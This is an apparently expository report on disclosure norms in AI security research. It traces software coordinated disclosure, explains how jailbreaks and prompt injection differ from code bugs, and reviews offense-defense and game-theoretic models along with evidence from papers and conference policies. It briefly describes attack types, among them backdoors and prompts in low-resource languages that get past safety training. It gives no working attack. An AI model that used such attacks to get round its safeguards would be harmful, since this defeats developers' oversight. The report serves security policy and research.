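# How disclosure norms and practitioner education shape participation in AI security research

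## What disclosure norms and AI security research are

AI security research means finding, explaining or fixing ways an adversary can make an AI system fail, leak information or cause harm. A disclosure norm is a shared expectation about whom the finder of a flaw should tell, when, and in how much detail. Most disclosure norms in AI security come from software security, where people had argued over them for decades before chatbots existed, and they fit AI systems imperfectly.

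Suppose someone using a company's AI assistant finds a way to make it reveal another customer's data. She could tell nobody. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) begins with a finder in a similar position, and its first answer to what she should do is "Maybe nothing", because she may be busy, the code may be somebody else's, or the product may be near the end of its life. She could instead tell the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the product. She could also sell what she knows, either to the vendor, if it pays for reports, or to a broker with his own clients, or she could publish it.

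Silence does not keep a flaw secret if other people are looking. Someone else, possibly an attacker, may find the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery, and as Householder and colleagues point out, not everyone who finds it will tell the first finder. Selling the flaw to a broker has a similar drawback, because a buyer who wants to use it has every reason to keep the vendor ignorant of it. Publishing it warns users and attackers on the same day. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025), a study of research ethics in the branch of AI that deals with language, cites the security firm Rapid7's finding that for more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities, attacks began within a day of disclosure. That figure covers only flaws that attackers went on to exploit widely, so it doesn't estimate how often publishing leads to an attack, but it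 does show how little time defenders can have. Telling the vendor is the safe choice if the vendor responds and acts.

### How software security came to its norms

Vendors and a small circle of experts once usually kept security flaws secret, on the theory that attackers could not use what they did not know. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled a large part of the early internet. The US defence research agency DARPA responded by setting up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosure ever since by taking in reports and bringing finders and vendors together. Lent and colleagues explain that such teams also help a finder who has no obvious vendor to approach and fears that attackers would exploit a public notice.

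When a flaw was reported only to the vendor, the vendor could leave it unfixed with little consequence to itself. In the 1990s, a movement for full disclosure grew up around mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Its members published the details of a flaw at once, whether or not a fix existed. They argued that users had a right to know and that vendors fixed only the flaws that embarrassed them. Critics replied that publishing the details gave attackers the means to exploit the flaws.

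Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) is a compromise in which the finder first tells the vendor privately, then publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. This keeps some of the pressure of full disclosure without exposing users from the first day. Under its *Responsible disclosure policy*, the AI security company HiddenLayer publishes an advisory 60 days after it discovers or learns of a flaw, and allows 30 more days in special circumstances. Householder and colleagues describe CVD as a loop in which everyone who knows of the flaw keeps asking what to do about it and who else needs to know, until the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". In 2017 they thought that most vendors and researchers in traditional computing had settled on a reasonable time to wait before publishing, but that many disclosure controversies had no single right answer.

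The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, in 2014 and revised it in 2018. Governments then began to require the practice. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI*, which introduces a common reporting system for AI flaws, that US civilian agencies must now adopt disclosure policies and that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt a coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) process.

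Netscape paid for reports of bugs in its browser as early as 1995, but such payments became common only in the 2010s, when platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd ran payment schemes for other companies. A vulnerability disclosure programme is a vendor's official channel and rules for receiving reports of flaws, and a bug bounty is one that pays for accepted reports. Some programmes add a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within stated rules. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), earlier research found that bounties raise the number of reports, often for less than the vendor would spend on its own security work.

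This settlement suited products that their makers could repair quickly. It was under strain even before AI. Householder and colleagues expected internet-connected household and industrial devices to reopen the old arguments, because repairing one might mean replacing its hardware.

### Where a flaw in a model differs from a bug in code

Many flaws in AI products are ordinary bugs. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) find that the existing system for handling vulnerabilities works well for bugs such as memory errors in TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library. Flaws in the trained model are harder to handle. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give output its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. A prompt injection is text that someone plants in material a model reads, such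 as a web page or an email, and that the model follows as an instruction. Flaws like these can differ from bugs in code in four ways: they may have no clean patch, they may transfer to other vendors' models, they may appear only some of the time, and their harm may lie in what the model says.

Security practitioners distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which reduces the damage but leaves the weakness in place. Bugs in code can often be fixed, often with a small change. A model has no faulty line to delete. Its developer can retrain it or put filters around it, but neither guarantees that the behaviour is gone. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters so that an image classifier mislabels them, which researchers have studied for over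 a decade with little progress. If the public can download the model, the developer also cannot recall the copies. This disrupts the timetable of coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), because when no fix is coming, the deadline only sets the date on which an open flaw becomes public.

The same flaw may also exist in products that the finder never tested. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, call such flaws transferable, since similar systems often share a weakness. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the same observation and adds that several parties may have a part in the remedy. Similarly, in software, Spring and colleagues explain that every program implementing a flawed communications protocol inherits the flaw. But a protocol has a designer or a standards body responsible for repairing it, while nobody has that responsibility for a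 jailbreak that works on five companies' models. Longpre and colleagues found that companies do not share the reports they receive by default, so the finder has to tell each company herself, and one may reveal the flaw before the others have fixed it.

CERT/CC has begun to take on this task for AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* describes a link between FLARE-AI and CERT/CC's reporting platform, where staff review each incoming report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the relevant developers.

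A bug in code usually does the same thing each time someone triggers it, but a model's output varies from one run to the next, so the same input can draw forbidden output on one try and a refusal on another. If an input draws forbidden output once in fifty tries, a vendor who tests it ten times has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may well close the report. The finder would need roughly 150 clean tries in a row to say with 95 per cent confidence that a repair had brought the rate below one in fifty. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports about a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears. The vendor of an online service can also change the model without telling anyone, and the finder, who cannot see which version she is using, may fail to reproduce her own result.

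The remaining difference is over what counts as harm. Any security team would recognise the leaking assistant in the example as a breach of confidentiality. But when a model gives a stranger instructions for a weapon or encourages a user's delusions, no one has broken into a system and no data has leaked. Sinha and colleagues observe that security testers have mainly focused on damage to organisations, whereas generative AI raises concerns about users' mental health and society at large.

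CERT/CC defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". Longpre and colleagues define an AI flaw in almost the same words but broaden the policy, which can concern safety, security or any other undesirable effect of using the system. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee go further in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposing a separate disclosure process for AI because they consider current reporting of AI harms ad hoc and the problems of machine-learning models distinct.

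Others see no need for special treatment. In what Piao and colleagues call the outcome-oriented view, how a failure happens matters less than whether it violates a security property. A command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database query or a language model. Supporters can cite two rules of the CVE programme, which issues the standard identifiers for known vulnerabilities. As Spring and colleagues quote them, an issue must count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one, and should count if the body assigning identifiers finds that it violates the product's security policy. Neither rule mentions how the failure happens. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that attackers take the weakest way in and do not care whether it is "AI". They add that software has unpatchable flaws too, citing Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors,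 and the protocol that routes traffic across the internet.

This argument is convincing about what counts as a vulnerability, but it is less help to the finder in deciding what to do next. Even if she knows that a prompt injection qualifies, she still has to work out which of several vendors to write to, and what to do if the deadline arrives and no fix exists. Software security has faced this situation, as with Spectre, but only as an exception. Even Sinha and colleagues think that unpatchable AI flaws may need longer disclosure timelines and coordination among more parties.

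The outcome view is hard to apply to harmful output because the result depends heavily on whose policy counts. If a developer's published rules forbid certain output, a jailbreak that produces it violates an explicit policy, but people can still dispute whether that is a security policy. Piao and colleagues support the view that it is not with a comparison to spell-checkers, whose makers nobody expects to block spelling corrections in abusive messages. On that reading, AI is new in how much harm people expect the vendor to prevent. The comparison is weaker for a model that writes the abusive message itself.

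### Who does the work

Participation in AI security research covers who does the research, in what role, and how often, as well as who is absent or leaves. The roles differ mainly in how closely the person is connected to the developer, and that connection largely determines which disclosure norms apply.

Company red teams work closest to the system. Red teaming is deliberately probing a system as an adversary would, in order to find its failures, and an in-house team can do it before release, with access that outsiders lack. The company owns the team's findings and decides how much to make public. Contractors do similar work from outside, often under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a researcher to share findings without the company's consent. By signing an NDA before the work starts, a contractor gives up the choice between telling the vendor and publishing.

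A third-party researcher tests a system without being the developer's employee or contractor. Most academics are in this position. Their home field is adversarial machine learning, the academic study of attacks on learned models and of defences against them, and they make their careers by publishing. Lent and colleagues count an open-access paper or preprint as a form of public disclosure, which means that an academic who posts an attack before telling any vendor has in effect chosen full disclosure, perhaps without thinking of it in those terms. They compare much of this research to the work of a "grey hat", security slang for someone who breaks into systems without permission but with the aim of improving security. (A "white hat" typically has the owner's permission, and a "black hat" is a criminal.)

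Bounty hunters are third-party researchers who work for rewards within the scope a vendor sets. Hobbyists probe models out of curiosity or to gain standing among their peers. They post many of their jailbreaks straight to social media, which Longpre and colleagues attribute partly to reporting channels that even experienced researchers struggle to find. Students learn from published attacks, courses, colleagues, and capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises, in which solving a challenge reveals a hidden string that proves success. One person can hold several of these roles in the same year.

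All third-party researchers face a legal risk that employees and contractors mostly avoid. A company's terms of service may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. Longpre and Appel warn that a broad reading of such terms can deter people from looking for flaws at all, so they want developers to offer a safe harbour.

These groups differ in training and habits. Sinha and colleagues cite a review that found that people who red-team AI models and people who red-team conventional software work mostly separately, with their own conferences and resources. Someone who comes to AI from software security probably already knows about CVD, while someone from machine learning may have learned to post the paper first.

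## Arguments and models of whether publishing attacks helps

Publishing an attack on an AI system informs both the people who might use the attack and the people who might stop it. Whether publishing makes anyone safer depends largely on which group gains more. Writers on AI governance have tended to worry about what attackers learn, while writers from computer security have tended to worry about the effects of keeping attacks secret.

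### What attackers and defenders gain

In the dispute over OpenAI's staged release of its text generator GPT-2, both sides borrowed their arguments from software disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) then asked whether those arguments held outside software. Their paper, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, lists the factors that determine whether published knowledge helps attackers or defenders more.

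Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing an attack adds to the danger only if it gives attackers something they would otherwise have lacked. Attackers might have discovered the flaw themselves, heard of it from other attackers, or waited for another research group to publish it. Researchers often defend publication on the last of these grounds, saying that someone else will publish soon anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept that excuse, because if each group can point to the next one, no group ever has a reason to hold back. They think a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to follow.

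The attacker must also be able to use what he reads. That depends on whether he follows research, how much of the attack the paper contains, and how much skill and equipment he must supply himself. He can sometimes use defensive work too, for example by studying a published detector to learn how to evade it. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply an attack but not to discover it, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". This range depends on what the researcher releases. Working code extends it to people with very little skill, while an insight alone mainly helps experts who had nearly found the attack themselves.

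The same two points apply to defenders. They benefit from hearing about one flaw in a system that has many hidden ones, but they learn nothing new from a warning about a technology's single obvious misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe then ask how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it.

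Software does well by these standards. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own, so secrecy protects less. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 case in which a researcher with a computer-security background published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publishing nuclear research favors attackers even more, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

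Shevlane and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to defend than software because its misuse often works on people. In one case they cite, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. A detector might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls and put up with false alarms, and attackers could train their own system to get past it. The defenders in such cases are often large technology companies with enough researchers that they might well have had the insight without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will be bad for security in "a significant fraction of cases" in AI, and more often than in computer security. They leave out every other benefit of open science, so their conclusion is only one input to a decision about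 publishing.

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about AI as a tool for attacking others, and their analysis fits some attacks on AI systems better than others. If an assistant reveals another customer's data because of a faulty permission check, the company can repair the check on its own servers and every user has the fix the same day. The case for publishing after the fix is then about as strong as any in software. A jailbreak that makes a model write convincing fraudulent letters is closer to the example of voice imitation, because the victims are outside the system and no update reaches them. But hobbyists also find jailbreaks for fun, so a determined fraudster may not need the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe don't say how to weigh their factors when these conflict, as they do here, and much depends on how hard the particular jailbreak was to find.

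### The case against secrecy

"Security by obscurity" means relying on hiding how a system works to keep it safe. Cryptographers have distrusted it since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the system. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) collect the security community's reasons for this distrust and ask how far they apply to AI.

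Hall and colleagues concede that secrecy makes an attacker's job harder, because the attacker must first work out how a system is built. But they argue that an owner who relies on concealment gets a false sense of security, and that the flaw is there whether or not anyone has written about it. A good attack paper also teaches other designers what to avoid. With enough people looking, someone will find each bug, an idea that programmers call "many eyes". Hall and colleagues add a caution from the security writer Bruce Schneier that this works only if people actually study the code and developers fix what they find.

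None of this is a case for full disclosure. Hall and colleagues report that security researchers generally favour coordinated disclosure, which is much the same as what Shevlane and Dafoe recommend for a flaw that has a fix. The two groups disagree about whether the public should eventually be told about a flaw that has no fix.

Hall and colleagues give a good example of such a flaw, though they use it to show how openness developed. Around the 2000s, companies and public bodies released data about individuals, such as film-viewing histories and census records, after removing the names. Researchers then showed that they could identify many of the people. Critics had raised doubts well before, but only the demonstrated attacks persuaded organisations to take the risk seriously. No one has since found a perfect method of anonymising data, but organisations became more reluctant to publish it,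 and theorists developed differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what a released statistic can reveal about any one person. These changes did not help the people whose records were already public.

The remedy in that case was to stop relying on something that didn't work. Publishing a flaw can therefore help even when no one can fix it, but only if the people who read the warning can act on it. A company that learns that no filter reliably stops prompt injection can decide not to give its assistant access to customer files. But when a jailbreak extracts instructions for a weapon, the people in danger may never have used the model and can't protect themselves by switching it off. The developer could withdraw the model, unless copies are already public.

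Hall and colleagues also identify problems that experience in security doesn't cover. If a model can be made to reveal its training data, the finder might owe a warning to the developer, the data's owner or the people the data describes, and their interests may conflict. Publishing the measure a developer uses to tune or test a system can also make that measure easier to game. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this effect in security, where disclosure doesn't usually make a system less useful for its purpose.

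Both camps assume that finding flaws makes systems safer in the long run, but this may be wrong. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out, from data on ordinary software, that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a program at a constant rate over long periods. If they do, each repair leaves about as many vulnerabilities to find as before, and searching for them does little to improve security. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found that vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD seemed to be running out, but his later analysis of a larger data set found that the decline started later and was slower than he had predicted. The problem Rescorla raised could be worse for language models. If jailbreaks are practically endless, one more example does little for defenders, though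 they could still learn something important from a new class of attack.

### How many days an attacker has

A small calculation, made for this report with round numbers chosen for convenience, illustrates the disagreement.

Count the days on which an attacker knows of a flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed. If the finder publishes at once and the vendor takes P days to fix it, the exposure is P. If she reports it privately and the vendor takes F days, attackers know nothing at first but may rediscover the flaw while they wait. Suppose they do so at a constant daily rate r. The probability that they have found it by day t is 1 − e^(−rt), and adding that up over the F days gives the expected exposure:

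F − (1 − e^(−rF))/r

| Time to a fix | Attackers' average time to rediscovery | Exposure if published at once | Expected exposure if reported privately |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 days if public, 90 if private | 365 days | 10 days | about 10 days |
| 10 days if public, 90 if private | 30 days | 10 days | about 61 days |
| No fix within a year | 365 days | 365 days | about 134 days |
| No fix within a year | 30 days | 365 days | about 335 days |

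With slow rediscovery, the two policies do equally well. With fast rediscovery, publishing does much better, because attackers already know about the flaw for most of the vendor's 90 days. When there is no fix, silence does better. (In those rows, "reported privately" amounts to saying nothing in public for the year.) But however long the flaw stays open, silence reduces exposure on average by no more than the time attackers need to find the flaw themselves. If they need a month, a researcher who keeps an unfixable jailbreak secret for years prevents at most a month of exposure on average.

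When rediscovery is slow, expected exposure under private reporting grows roughly with the square of F, the wait for the vendor. Halving that wait from 90 days to 45 therefore cuts expected exposure from about 10 days to under 3. This is less than the exposure from publishing at once, even if the vendor responds to publicity in 10 days.

The value of r has to be estimated from data, and for software there is some evidence. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that 12.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities in their data had more than one discoverer, with 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser and 21.9 per cent for Android. Earlier estimates ranged from 1 to 9 per cent. The first row of the table, with an average of 365 days to rediscovery, implies a 22 per cent chance within 90 days, which is already at the high end. If the chance over 90 days were 12.7 per cent, private reporting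 would leave about 6 days of exposure and would be the better policy. However, Herr and colleagues also found that over 60 per cent of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure, so r is not constant, and a second finder, when there is one, tends to arrive early in the wait. These figures also do not count attackers who found a flaw and kept it to themselves.

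They also predate AI tools that search for bugs. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau about the mailing list that receives security reports for the Linux kernel. Two years earlier the list received two or three reports a week. By 2026 it received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day it also received reports of the same bug from two different people, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

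In August, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml programming language, described an even faster case. According to Willison's (2026) account of his post, someone was probing a website for a flaw within about ten minutes of developers sharing a patch for discussion. Madhavapeddy would normally expect the discussion to take a few days and a release to follow within a week or two. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that he could also get his own AI agents to find the exploit from a rough idea of the bug.

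These accounts come from maintainers and concern bugs in code, and a probe is not a successful break-in. Still, they suggest that for some software the table's first row is out of date and the second is more accurate. Private and public disclosure are also harder to separate in an open-source project, because developers who discuss a patch publicly reveal the flaw to anyone watching.

The calculation leaves out several things, and they don't all favour the same side. It counts a day when one attacker knows of a flaw the same as a day when thousands do. Publication reaches everyone in the Goldilocks zone at once, whereas someone who rediscovers a flaw may keep it secret, so a day of exposure after publication is usually worse. On the other hand, the calculation ignores what users can do to protect themselves once warned. It also assumes that no attacker already knew of the flaw, that private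 reports never leak, and that a single vendor is responsible for the fix. It treats P and F as given, although a deadline may shorten F.

The calculation also counts time only until the vendor has a fix, but users install patches late, and patches can fail. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that patches fail. In five software environments whose flaws had no public description or fix, AI agents tried to exploit each flaw and, separately, to repair it. Repair scores were higher in two environments and attack scores in three. After a change to the software had stopped the original exploit, another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 test intervals, about 18 per cent, although some of those intervals captured half-finished work. In a separate series of contests, an attacking agent that could read the defender's patch won 115 of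 117 rounds. That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attacker also won whenever the repair broke the program, and the researchers had reviewed patches in detail for only five rounds.

The study by Heldt and colleagues bears on F, which should run until a repair holds up against new attacks. If the first patch often fails, both private reporting and recovery after publication take longer than one would infer from the vendor's announcement. The study also illustrates a drawback of withholding that is hard to express in days. Heldt and colleagues kept the code, exploits and patches private while disclosure was pending, so other researchers can recompute their tables but have to ask for access to rerun the experiments. The study can't settle whether to publish, because it did not compare published flaws with withheld ones under otherwise equal conditions.

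### Games between finders, vendors and attackers

Economists have long modelled disclosure as a game in which each side acts on what it expects the others to do. In the classic version, which Arora, Telang and Xu published in 2008, a coordinator sets a deadline and a vendor decides when to patch. The best deadline falls between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. A 2019 model by Canann added profit-seeking attackers and users who differ in whether they patch. In that model, disclosure helps only if attackers would attack anyway and enough users install the update. The table's second row covers the first condition but not the second.

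Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, review this work and identify three conditions for coordinated disclosure to succeed. Attackers must not already know the flaw, vendors must patch it faster than attackers rediscover it, and turning a released patch into an exploit must take long enough for users to update. They argue that AI agents are weakening all three conditions, which shifts the important decision from the finder of a flaw to the developer of the AI model that finds it. They therefore model when a developer should release such an AI system, and to whom.

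In Landolt and colleagues' game, each round lasts a week. The attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and use it, or work backwards from a patch once one is released. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. Each attempt at a technical step succeeds with a probability that depends on the AI available. Because the defender has more steps to complete, giving both sides a better model doesn't make the defender safer. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defender's overall losses hardly changed. Giving defenders Mythos 24 rounds (about 168 days) early brought the frequency back to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied the inputs at random, some period of early access for defenders was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of draws.

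The game assumes that the defender has a longer path than the attacker, so it is unsurprising that a head start helps the defender. The size of the benefit is less well supported. Landolt and colleagues obtained the success probabilities by asking a language model to play five security experts and estimate them from benchmark results, and they chose the penalty for delay themselves. They acknowledge this and offer the result as support for a strategy, not for a particular number of days. The game also assumes that a patch can be written. If a flaw can't be patched, early access would still delay the attacker, who would have weaker tools, but the defender could not use the time to finish a repair.

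Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, ask who looks for flaws. (Sunoo Park is also an author of the 2025 paper with Hall and Mundahl, so the two papers are not independent.) In their model, hackers choose a system to examine. Good-faith hackers report what they find, while malicious ones exploit it or sell it. On average, a find is worth more to the malicious hackers. Systems are either open or closed, and a closed system costs more to examine because its design is secret or its owner sues people. A hacker's chance of being first is their skill weight divided by the total skill weight of everyone examining the same system.

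Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a flaw is worth 10 to a researcher who would report it and 100 to a criminal, each has an even chance of finding it first, and examining the closed system costs 20. The researcher can expect to gain 5, which is less than her cost, so she goes elsewhere. The criminal can expect to gain 50, so he examines the system. Concealment therefore deters the researcher but not the criminal. Park and Park prove that this carries over to many hackers and many systems. With enough hackers, in every stable outcome, any open system is more likely than any closed one to have its flaws found first by someone acting in good faith, and less likely to have them found first by someone malicious. The number of hackers needed need not be large, because if five on average examine a system, the chance that nobody does is below 1 per cent.

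The result concerns how open a system is to scrutiny rather than whether to publish a particular attack on it. Park and Park's model ends once someone finds the flaw, and it counts a good-faith find as a success because the finder can have the flaw repaired. If nobody can repair a jailbreak, finding it first is worth much less, and what the finder does next matters more. The proof also requires at least some good-faith hackers who can examine open systems at no cost. If everyone has to pay something, as anyone testing a subscription service does, Park and Park believe the conclusion still holds in practice but haven't shown it in general.

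### Five ways norms could change who takes part

If Park and Park are right about the mechanism, disclosure norms affect who looks for attacks as well as what happens to the findings. Norms could influence participation through legal risk, public credit, pay, published material to learn from, and access to models. Each of these gives a testable prediction.

Legal risk works like the cost of entry in the game. It most affects people who plan to report under their own names, because criminals don't ask permission. Restrictive terms of service are one source of this risk, and Hall and colleagues add that some AI researchers have been told to redact their findings. Threats and bans should first drive out outsiders without an institution's lawyers, shifting the work towards employees and contractors. A safe harbour should bring independent researchers back while making little difference to company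 staff. If companies adopted safe harbours and the same people kept reporting at the same rate, that would count against legal risk as an explanation.

For academics and many hobbyists, public credit is most of the reward. A confidentiality agreement takes it away, and a long embargo puts it at risk because someone else may publish the same attack first. Permanent confidentiality would therefore probably leave the field to people with salaries, while a short delay with guaranteed publication would probably drive away few academics or hobbyists. As rediscovery speeds up, even a short delay carries a greater risk of losing credit. The software engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) describes the old arrangement as an exchange. Maintainers of open-source software gave reporters prompt answers and credit, and reporters gave maintainers an insight they lacked and kept quiet while they fixed the problem.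 He thinks none of those premises still holds. If maintainers generally come to agree with him, they'll have less reason to give credit, and reporters who work for it may leave.

Pay makes reporting a flaw more attractive relative to selling or ignoring it. It should draw in more people, particularly those for whom a typical reward is a lot of money, and direct them towards the flaws the vendor has agreed to pay for. Flaws outside a programme's scope, such as those that harm people who aren't the vendor's customers, should therefore get less attention.

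Rewards may also lower the quality of reports, because when AI makes a report almost effortless to produce, any reward can attract people who don't check what they send. In Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026), the maintainer of that open-source library describes adding a false comment saying that a safe piece of code might overflow. Within days he began to receive urgent reports of the imaginary vulnerability. This can happen without money, but money may make it worse. According to press coverage quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026), the data-transfer project curl suspended its paid bounty in January 2026 because of an "explosion in AI slop reports". A bounty could thus increase the number of people sending reports and wear out those who have to read them.

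Newcomers learn the work largely from published attacks. If finders keep their methods private, knowledge passes between colleagues, and entry would probably narrow to people who already know someone in the field. If they publish in detail, especially with code, more beginners should enter, and much of their early work should imitate what was published. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, publication most helps attackers in the "Goldilocks zone", who can apply an attack but couldn't have discovered it. Students with the same level of skill are in that zone too, and much of the dispute over teaching people to attack AI systems stems from this overlap. Researchers can try to help students without helping attackers, for instance by sharing code only with other scientists, but this also excludes students who lack the right contacts.

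A researcher also needs access to a model before she can test it or use it to look for flaws elsewhere. The developer chooses who gets the early access that Landolt and colleagues recommend. According to Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs*, the organisations that praised Mythos in its first month of restricted use included the UK government, Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and Oracle, while other governments and banks sought access. Early access can be a large advantage. Landolt and colleagues cite Mozilla's report that it used Mythos to find and repair 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release, roughly ten times as many as with the model's predecessor.

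Restricted access should therefore concentrate discoveries among large, established organisations and leave independent researchers and students to work on older or downloadable models. The strength of this effect depends on how developers choose who gets access. Heldt and colleagues, whose team included academics, ran one of their experiments through a provider's cyber-access programme, so such programmes don't exclude universities altogether.

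A single policy often changes several of these things at once. A company that opens a bug bounty starts paying outside researchers, may promise not to sue them, and may also forbid them to publish, which denies them public credit. If more outsiders then send reports, the increase alone doesn't show whether they came for the money or because they no longer feared being sued. A safe harbour without pay would help separate these effects, as would a change in publication rules at a programme whose rewards stayed the same.

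## Evidence from research papers and company policies

Most of the rules that might affect participation are public, in conferences' calls for papers and in companies' disclosure policies and terms of service. Published papers also record some of what researchers did after finding a flaw.

### What researchers write about disclosure

Lent and colleagues read 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. They found them by searching the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, for terms associated with known types of attack. These included adversarial examples, backdoor attacks, which plant a hidden behaviour in a model during training, and data reconstruction attacks, which recover private text from the numbers a model computes from it. For each paper, they noted whether the authors discussed ethics or misuse, whether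 the authors said they had told a vendor, and whether anyone could download the code.

Forty-one of the 80 papers contain no discussion of ethics. Thirty discuss possible misuse of the work, and none declares coordinated disclosure. Some authors who propose defences say they are impossible to misuse, while others worry that attackers could study a defence to get round it.

Lent and colleagues did not report the following counts, which come from their paper-by-paper list of findings. Papers on backdoors often discuss ethics (24 of 33), while papers on adversarial inputs (11 of 33) and data reconstruction (4 of 14) do so much less often. None of the six papers from 2019 and 2020 discusses ethics, compared with 12 of 19 from 2021 and 11 of 20 from 2024. The practice seems to have started around 2021 and then stopped spreading, although the yearly numbers are small.

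Lent and colleagues found no link to code, a dead link or an empty folder for 29 papers, or 36 per cent. They regard this as a failure of public disclosure, because a busy defender can't test her system against an attack that she would first have to rebuild. Usable code is missing for 15 of the 30 papers that present only a defence, but for just 12 of the 44 that present only an attack, so a student could run most of the attacks but only half of the defences. This pattern doesn't suggest that researchers were holding back dangerous tools.

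English appears in 78 of the 80 papers and is the only human language in 72. This gap affects security as well as fairness, since other researchers have shown that requests in less widely supported languages can get past a model's safety training. Only one paper in the sample, on Tibetan, covers a language that Lent and colleagues consider truly low-resource. They want researchers to cover more such languages but also to seek the consent of the people who speak them. Language researchers increasingly expect this consent, while security researchers testing software on their own machines usually don't.

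Most of the authors' institutions in Lent and colleagues' sample are in Asia, which suggests that English speakers do not do most of this work. Lent and colleagues recorded each institution's country but present the results by continent, and because they counted institutions, their data can't show how many individuals took part or how senior they were. The sample also leaves out the security conferences, whose authors may be distributed differently. Still, Asia is much less represented in the evidence on who discusses the norms. Lent and colleagues cite an earlier survey on the misuse of language technology in which three of the 48 respondents came from Asia and one from Africa, and they note that most governance documents on AI come from Western institutions.

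### Reasons a paper may not mention a vendor

Lent and colleagues searched each paper for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company", and recorded "No" if they found no account of coordinated disclosure. A researcher who contacted the vendor but didn't mention it in her paper is therefore counted the same as one who never considered doing so. The search is good evidence that nobody reported disclosure, but it doesn't show that nobody disclosed.

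In many cases, researchers also had nobody useful to tell. Some attacked small models they had trained themselves, so there was no outside vendor to notify. Many others attacked BERT and RoBERTa, language models that Google and Meta released years ago and that anyone can download. Those companies could still receive a report, but they can't repair the copies on other people's machines. Lent and colleagues recommend telling them anyway, or at least posting a notice where people download the model. Not reporting is harder to excuse in the few papers on attacks against commercial models such as OpenAI's, because the owner could have acted.

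Disclosure is also harder because reviewers in language processing like to see an experiment repeated on many models. Each additional model may have a different owner, and researchers can't automate their correspondence with owners the way they can automate experiments. Lent and colleagues still advise authors to contact vendors 60 to 90 days before publication, to say in the paper that they did so, and to explain any decision to withhold code.

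The sample provides little evidence about the flaws that vendors and researchers now argue over most. The search terms did not include "jailbreak" or "prompt injection", and Lent and colleagues deliberately left out preprints, where many attacks first appear. Outside the sample, they found researchers who reported an attack to OpenAI and published after the company responded.

### What conferences require of authors

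Security conferences have tightened their ethics rules in recent years, partly because University of Minnesota researchers submitted deliberately flawed code to the Linux kernel without its maintainers' consent. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy now has the clearest rule on disclosure. For its 2027 meeting, authors who find a vulnerability must disclose it by the deadline for answering reviewers' questions. The organisers strongly recommend disclosing before submission, and authors who haven't must explain why and describe their plan for disclosure. Reviewers may reject a paper because its authors have not told the vendor, and the chairs allow delays beyond the deadline only in exceptional situations.

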